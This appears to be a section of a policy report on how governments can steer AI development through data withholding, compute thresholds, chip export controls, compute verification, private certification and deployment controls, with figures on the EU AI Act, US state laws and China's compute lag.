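Licences don't help developers withhold hazardous data, because they don't indicate whether a work is dangerous. Open corpora may need more filtering than web text because scientific papers make up so much of them. The Common Pile was not screened for hazardous science.

EleutherAI released the Common Pile in June 2025 and *Deep Ignorance* two months later, so it has both the corpus and a tested filter. At 460 billion tokens, the filtered Common Pile is slightly smaller than the text that O'Brien and colleagues processed in a day and a half. But the word search would probably flag a much larger share of it, because papers are full of technical terms. Dropping every flagged document could remove much of the scientific text that makes up for an open corpus's lack of everyday writing. Its makers would need the slower second stage, the classifier, and the classifier's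 mistakes would matter more.

Even if a corpus were filtered well, the original files would remain in circulation, and publishing a list of what was removed would help people with harmful aims find it. For a similar reason, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they had filtered out.

A person with bad intentions could download a model whose developer never filtered its training data, rather than train one from scratch. One developer's filtering therefore protects the public only as far as the makers of equally capable open models also filter theirs, and nobody can currently require all of them to do so.

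A laboratory that creates a hazardous dataset can keep it from every AI developer by not publishing it. Only withholding at this stage affects developers who would never filter their own training data, and it works only until someone posts a copy. Withholding data might also allow models to be more open. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers have less reason to keep a model closed if the data needed to misuse it is controlled.

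Laboratories will not always withhold the right datasets, so others propose checks at later stages. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* would require a risk-benefit review before anyone trains a biological model on sensitive data. In the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat data governance as one part of prevention, along with rules for AI models and screening of synthetic DNA orders. A company that screens orders can refuse a dangerous sequence regardless of what data the customer's model was trained on.

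## Compute thresholds and chip export controls

If governments can't withhold ordinary text, they have to steer AI training mostly through computing power. Some laws set a compute threshold, and developers who use more than that to train a model take on extra duties. Export controls limit who can buy or rent advanced chips. Developers who accept the duties can still train a model of any size, but export controls can leave them without the chips.

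### What the thresholds require

The EU has the lowest threshold aimed at frontier models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. It must test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold.

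The Commission can also designate a smaller model using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the quality or size of the training dataset (measured in tokens, for example), the number of parameters, the results of capability tests and the number of users. EU law therefore already treats data as a reason to regulate a model, but only as a sign of its possible capabilities, and gives the Commission no power to withhold a dataset. Dataset size can also be misleading, since training Soofi S used more text than training Apertus 70B but only a twelfth of the compute.

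President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, which Evo 2 exceeds but none of the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained do. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

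California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Each lets developers meet some of the state's requirements by following an equivalent federal standard, if one is created.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
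| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| US executive order | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological sequences) | Revoked | Report training plans, security and test results |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. Companies with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework |
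| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident |

These laws produce information and some testing, but none requires a developer to get permission before training a model. SB 53 lets companies design and disclose their own safety practices and makes government bodies responsible for checking their claims (GovAI, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). California has no safety standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

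Models trained only on open text will probably stay below the American thresholds for now, because a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about eight passes over Common Corpus.

### Counting the compute

The Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on how to measure training compute. A provider can count its chips:

operations = chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved.

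A developer can also estimate training compute from the model's design, using the earlier formula of six operations per parameter per token. For DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which can each perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, that would be about 10²⁵ operations. The design formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the two figures agree if the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, which is plausible. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true value.

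Under the guidelines, compute used to generate synthetic training text also counts towards the total, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, because it is meant to make the model more capable. The exception is publicly accessible synthetic data, so a developer who downloads FinePhrase doesn't count the compute used to generate it. A developer who has a large model rewrite trillions of tokens in private must count that compute, which at the rate of the REWIRE dataset could add more than half to the total for a 10²⁶ run.

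The exemption is practical because developers often can't know how much compute someone else used to generate a dataset. But it also lets a company use a lot of compute to generate a public synthetic dataset without anyone having to count that compute toward a model's total. Open collections of generated text therefore help developers stay below the threshold, though only slightly when a small model generated the text. California's law counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but does not mention generated text.

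Two other thresholds in the guidelines affect small developers. The Commission generally treats a model that generates text, images or video as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Comma 2T took about 8 × 10²², so its developers would not have to file a training-data summary. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 took about 5% of V3's chip time, so an outsider who had done the same work would have had no provider's duties. New York's legislators tried to cover one such case in the bill they first passed in 2025, which included models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

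### The chip rules for China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has often revised the details. For example, in April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and three months later it let them resume (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, relaxed its chip rules again in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS decides case by case whether to license exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers. A laboratory in the United States must test samples, and the buyer must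 screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. BIS still presumes it will refuse applications for more powerful chips and for Chinese-owned companies based elsewhere. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that exports to these companies need a license wherever the companies are.

Deliveries of the newly permitted chips were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. By then the Chinese government was part of the obstacle. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August but required most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, to stay outside the mainland. Meanwhile, Chinese-made chips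 had taken over much of the market. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing time to Chinese technology companies, without the chips ever entering China.

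BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to end this. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already supply such computing have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies run. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company.

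The threshold for a "significant" amount is fairly high. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running all year at a third of their peak speed, they would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice what DeepSeek-V3's training took. BIS adds up the chips in data centres that operate as a single linked system, but apparently not in separate ones. Generating training text doesn't need linked chips, so a Chinese company might be able to do it by renting several batches, each below the limit.

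The politics of chip export controls are less stable than the supply chain. Chips are easy to withhold in principle, but the United States has not consistently wanted to do so. BIS normally drafts chip export rules, but according to TechSpot, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one after accusing Commerce of obstruction. Nvidia's former chief executive had lobbied President Trump for looser controls.

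### What the shortage has done

The United States has restricted chip exports to China, but no one limits Chinese developers' access to ordinary text. They can download Common Crawl and FineWeb like anyone else, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than twice as many tokens as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. China is therefore the closest thing to a natural experiment on developers with plenty of text and too few chips.

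Estimates of China's compute are rough. Epoch AI researchers found that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers and China about 15%, but their inventory covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total. Smuggling also complicates the count. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is slightly more than the computing equipment at Colossus 2 draws.

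Chinese developers say the shortage of advanced chips hurts them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on these chips and had never been money. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of the team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20% or less.

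Executives have reasons to complain about shortages, so an admission in a technical paper is better evidence of one. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because its training had used fewer operations, and that it planned to close the gap with more pretraining compute. Models get this knowledge from pretraining text, yet DeepSeek attributed the gap to compute.

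The best-known measure of the resulting lag also comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index of capability. In January 2026, Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

A rough calculation suggests that a shortage of compute could explain a lag of that size. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses estimates that the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, and that better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective each year. Together, the frontier's effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. If Chinese developers had the same algorithms and a fifth of the compute, the frontier would have passed their current level about seven months earlier. The match is partly luck, because a country's total computing power is a poor guide to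 the size of its largest training run.

It is also hard to tell how much of China's lag the chip controls caused. Chinese developers have trained on smuggled and rented chips, and American companies accuse them of distilling American models, so the lag might have been longer under stricter enforcement. American companies also have far more money, which could produce a gap without any controls. Mistral, in Europe, is a partial comparison. It can buy any chip it can afford and download the same text, yet its models have generally trailed the best Chinese ones, so access to chips is not enough to reach the frontier. The chip controls probably account for some of China's lag, whereas Fan and colleagues, in the closest measurement of the effect of excluding refused text, found almost no loss of general ability.

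### Why published text escapes export control

American law mostly prevents the government from controlling exports of training data as it controls exports of chips, because the export regulations do not apply to published technology or software. Technology or software counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on an open website is enough. The exceptions are narrow and include some encryption code and files for 3D-printing guns. A separate provision exempts printed books, newspapers and sheet music.

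BIS followed the same principle when it first tried to control model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models but did not restrict open-weight models. BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

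China has taken a similar approach. In October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with an exemption for anything already public through papers or open-source releases, according to an AsiaOne report that month. The draft would still restrict some unpublished technology.

The exemption for published material exists partly to protect free speech and partly because licensing such material would be impractical. If thousands of people have already copied a file, a licence requirement would restrict only those who apply for a licence. An open corpus is published by design, so export law does not stop anyone from sending it abroad. Unpublished post-training data and laboratory measurements do not have the same protection.

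### Cheaper training

The most common objection to compute governance is that training keeps getting cheaper. If better algorithms cut the compute needed 2.8-fold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The work chips do per dollar also grows about 1.4-fold a year, so the two trends together cut the cost tenfold in about 20 months. This creates a conflict in setting a threshold, which has to rise as developers use more compute if it is to cover only the frontier, but has to fall if it is to keep covering a particular dangerous ability that takes less and less compute to train.

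The MIT paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* turns this trend into a forecast. It compares a leading developer, whose spending on compute grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 per model. Both start with 10²⁰ operations and benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. The leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, and the meek developer's grows 3.9-fold.

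Their model then converts compute into loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The formula comes from the Chinchilla study:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × compute^(−0.155).

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because human writing is never fully predictable. Subtracting the leader's loss from the meek developer's gives the gap after *t* years:

gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*)).

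The gap between the two developers starts at zero, peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, and shrinks to about 0.10 after nine years and 0.03 after 15. It shrinks because both approach the same floor, and the leader, who nears it first, then has little left to gain. If this is right, limiting access to compute only delays the spread of powerful models.

If the forecast holds, open corpora would also become more important. After nine years, $1,000 would buy about 2 × 10²¹ actual operations. By the Chinchilla rule, a training run that size needs about 80 billion tokens. The filtered Common Pile has more than five times as many, so a developer with that budget would not need to ask anyone's permission to use text.

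The forecast assumes that the meek developer gets every algorithmic improvement immediately, but companies increasingly keep theirs secret. It also measures models by how well they predict a fixed body of human text. The researchers say they are unsure whether the forecast holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on their own synthetic data, which is now how the best models gain many of their skills. They add that a tiny difference in loss can mean a large difference in ability, for example if the difference comes from the few tokens that require arithmetic, and that small advantages can decide a contest between rivals.

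The researchers' data are mixed on whether other models are catching up with the best ones. Among commercial models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the gap to the best model on a hard exam has closed quickly. But frontier companies make many of those cheap models, so the trend is better evidence of who can use good models than of who can train them. The gap between open models of a fixed size and the best models seemed to be constant or growing.

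Defenders of compute governance reply that cheaper training helps the biggest developers too. Lennart Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that efficiency gains let more people reach an existing level of ability, while the developers with the most compute use them to reach new levels first. New dangers would then appear first at a few large companies, which governments can watch, and the rest of society would have some time to prepare. The MIT researchers make a similar point about a "governance window", though they warn that it also lets a few companies gather power. On this view, a threshold gives governments early warning. Jonathan Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

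A developer can also match a large training run with a smaller one by using more compute after training, such as by having the model generate many answers and pick the best, or reason for longer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses these methods. He notes that the EU threshold and the old American one both ignore compute used after training. He also cites three ways to stay under a threshold during training: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging a model that someone has already trained.

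In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched the performance of OpenAI's best reasoning model, yet its total training compute was about a third of the EU's threshold. A regulator relying on that threshold alone would have missed one of the most capable models of its time.

This objection is strong against training thresholds but weaker against chip controls, because running a model also takes chips. A company with few chips has to run fewer copies of its model or limit how long each one reasons. The November rule covers data centres that train or run models for Chinese companies. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories may respond by training at home and running their models overseas.

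Ansari also assessed 20 ways governments could directly monitor, verify or restrict the running of models, and found that commercial providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them. None would work adequately against a hostile state that runs its own data centres, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards inside it. Requests to a model are also far more numerous and harder to attribute than training runs, and monitoring them raises privacy problems. So he would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add controls on use.

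### Relying on reported figures

Nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm the 2.8 million chip-hours it reported. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent way to check how much compute a developer used, or whether it disclosed all its training runs. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, which makes it harder to detect and measure.

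Compute offers more to check than text does. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing. In one set of experiments, software used such signals to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. However, the experiments did not include attempts to disguise training, and cloud companies' records do not cover companies that train on their own chips.

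The longer-term answer would be to meter the chips. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, memory use and traffic, but they are meant for debugging, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. A purpose-built meter would need a component that the owner can't alter. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop one, and another four years to get it into enough data centres. He worries that by then a few companies in friendly countries may no longer control the supply chain, so nobody could impose the meter on everyone.

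One advantage of such meters over the methods for verifying training data described earlier is that they would not require information about what a developer trained on.

### Dean Ball's private alternative

Policy researcher Dean Ball doubts that any government agency could keep up with AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that the frontier moves so fast that a fixed threshold soon covers small firms that can't afford to comply. He also notes that thresholds designed before reasoning models existed would have missed those models. Companies now update their models almost weekly, which makes it unclear which version a rule applies to. He would therefore regulate the companies that build frontier models, including their security and internal practices, instead of individual models.

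Under his proposal, the government would license several private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for damages) over harm that their customers cause by misusing their models. The organisations would compete on cost and methods, and the government would supervise them so that they did not compete by lowering standards.

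A company facing large lawsuits would have good reason to join Ball's scheme, which doesn't require anyone to count computing operations. But its legal protection would offer little to a foreign developer that American courts can't easily reach, or to an anonymous group that posts a model online. Ball accepts this and aims for "a modicum of order" instead of complete control. Competing certifiers may also have a commercial reason to be lenient, and the scheme depends on the government noticing when they are.

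California has adopted a weaker version. According to Moses, under SB 813 the state will approve independent auditors, whom developers may choose to hire. A court may consider an audit when someone sues over harm from AI, but passing one does not settle the case. The state has until May 2027 to decide how to choose the auditors.

### Levers that need neither data nor compute

Governments have other options that work the same way whatever text a developer trained a model on. Each acts on the developer, the finished model or its users.

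Evaluations test what a model can do, while compute thresholds are only a rough proxy for it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, and the EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to run tests themselves. Tests could reveal a dangerous ability in a model too small to meet any threshold, but only if someone chooses to test that model. They also happen after training, when the model already exists and could be stolen.

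Disclosure rules like California's give governments and the public information that companies would otherwise keep. Companies write most of these disclosures themselves, so Moses wants the state to require independent evaluators. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California officials proposed independent monitors inside AI laboratories in November 2026. The FRONTIER Act, an updated bill in Congress, would set a national minimum for AI rules and recognise AI that improves itself as a source of catastrophic risk. Laws such as SB 53 protect employees who report safety problems, and those employees can reveal things that no company report would include.

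Liability makes a developer pay for harm after the fact, without a regulator having to predict it. It suits ordinary harms better than catastrophes, since no company could pay for a pandemic. It also requires someone to prove which model caused the harm.

Controls on deployment come closest to a power to refuse. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model in Europe or order its provider to withdraw it. California's November proposals include emergency shutdowns. Companies that run models on their own servers can also close the accounts of suspicious customers, as Anthropic does. These controls work on a model its owner can switch off, such as Claude, but a government can do much less once people have downloaded a model's weights.
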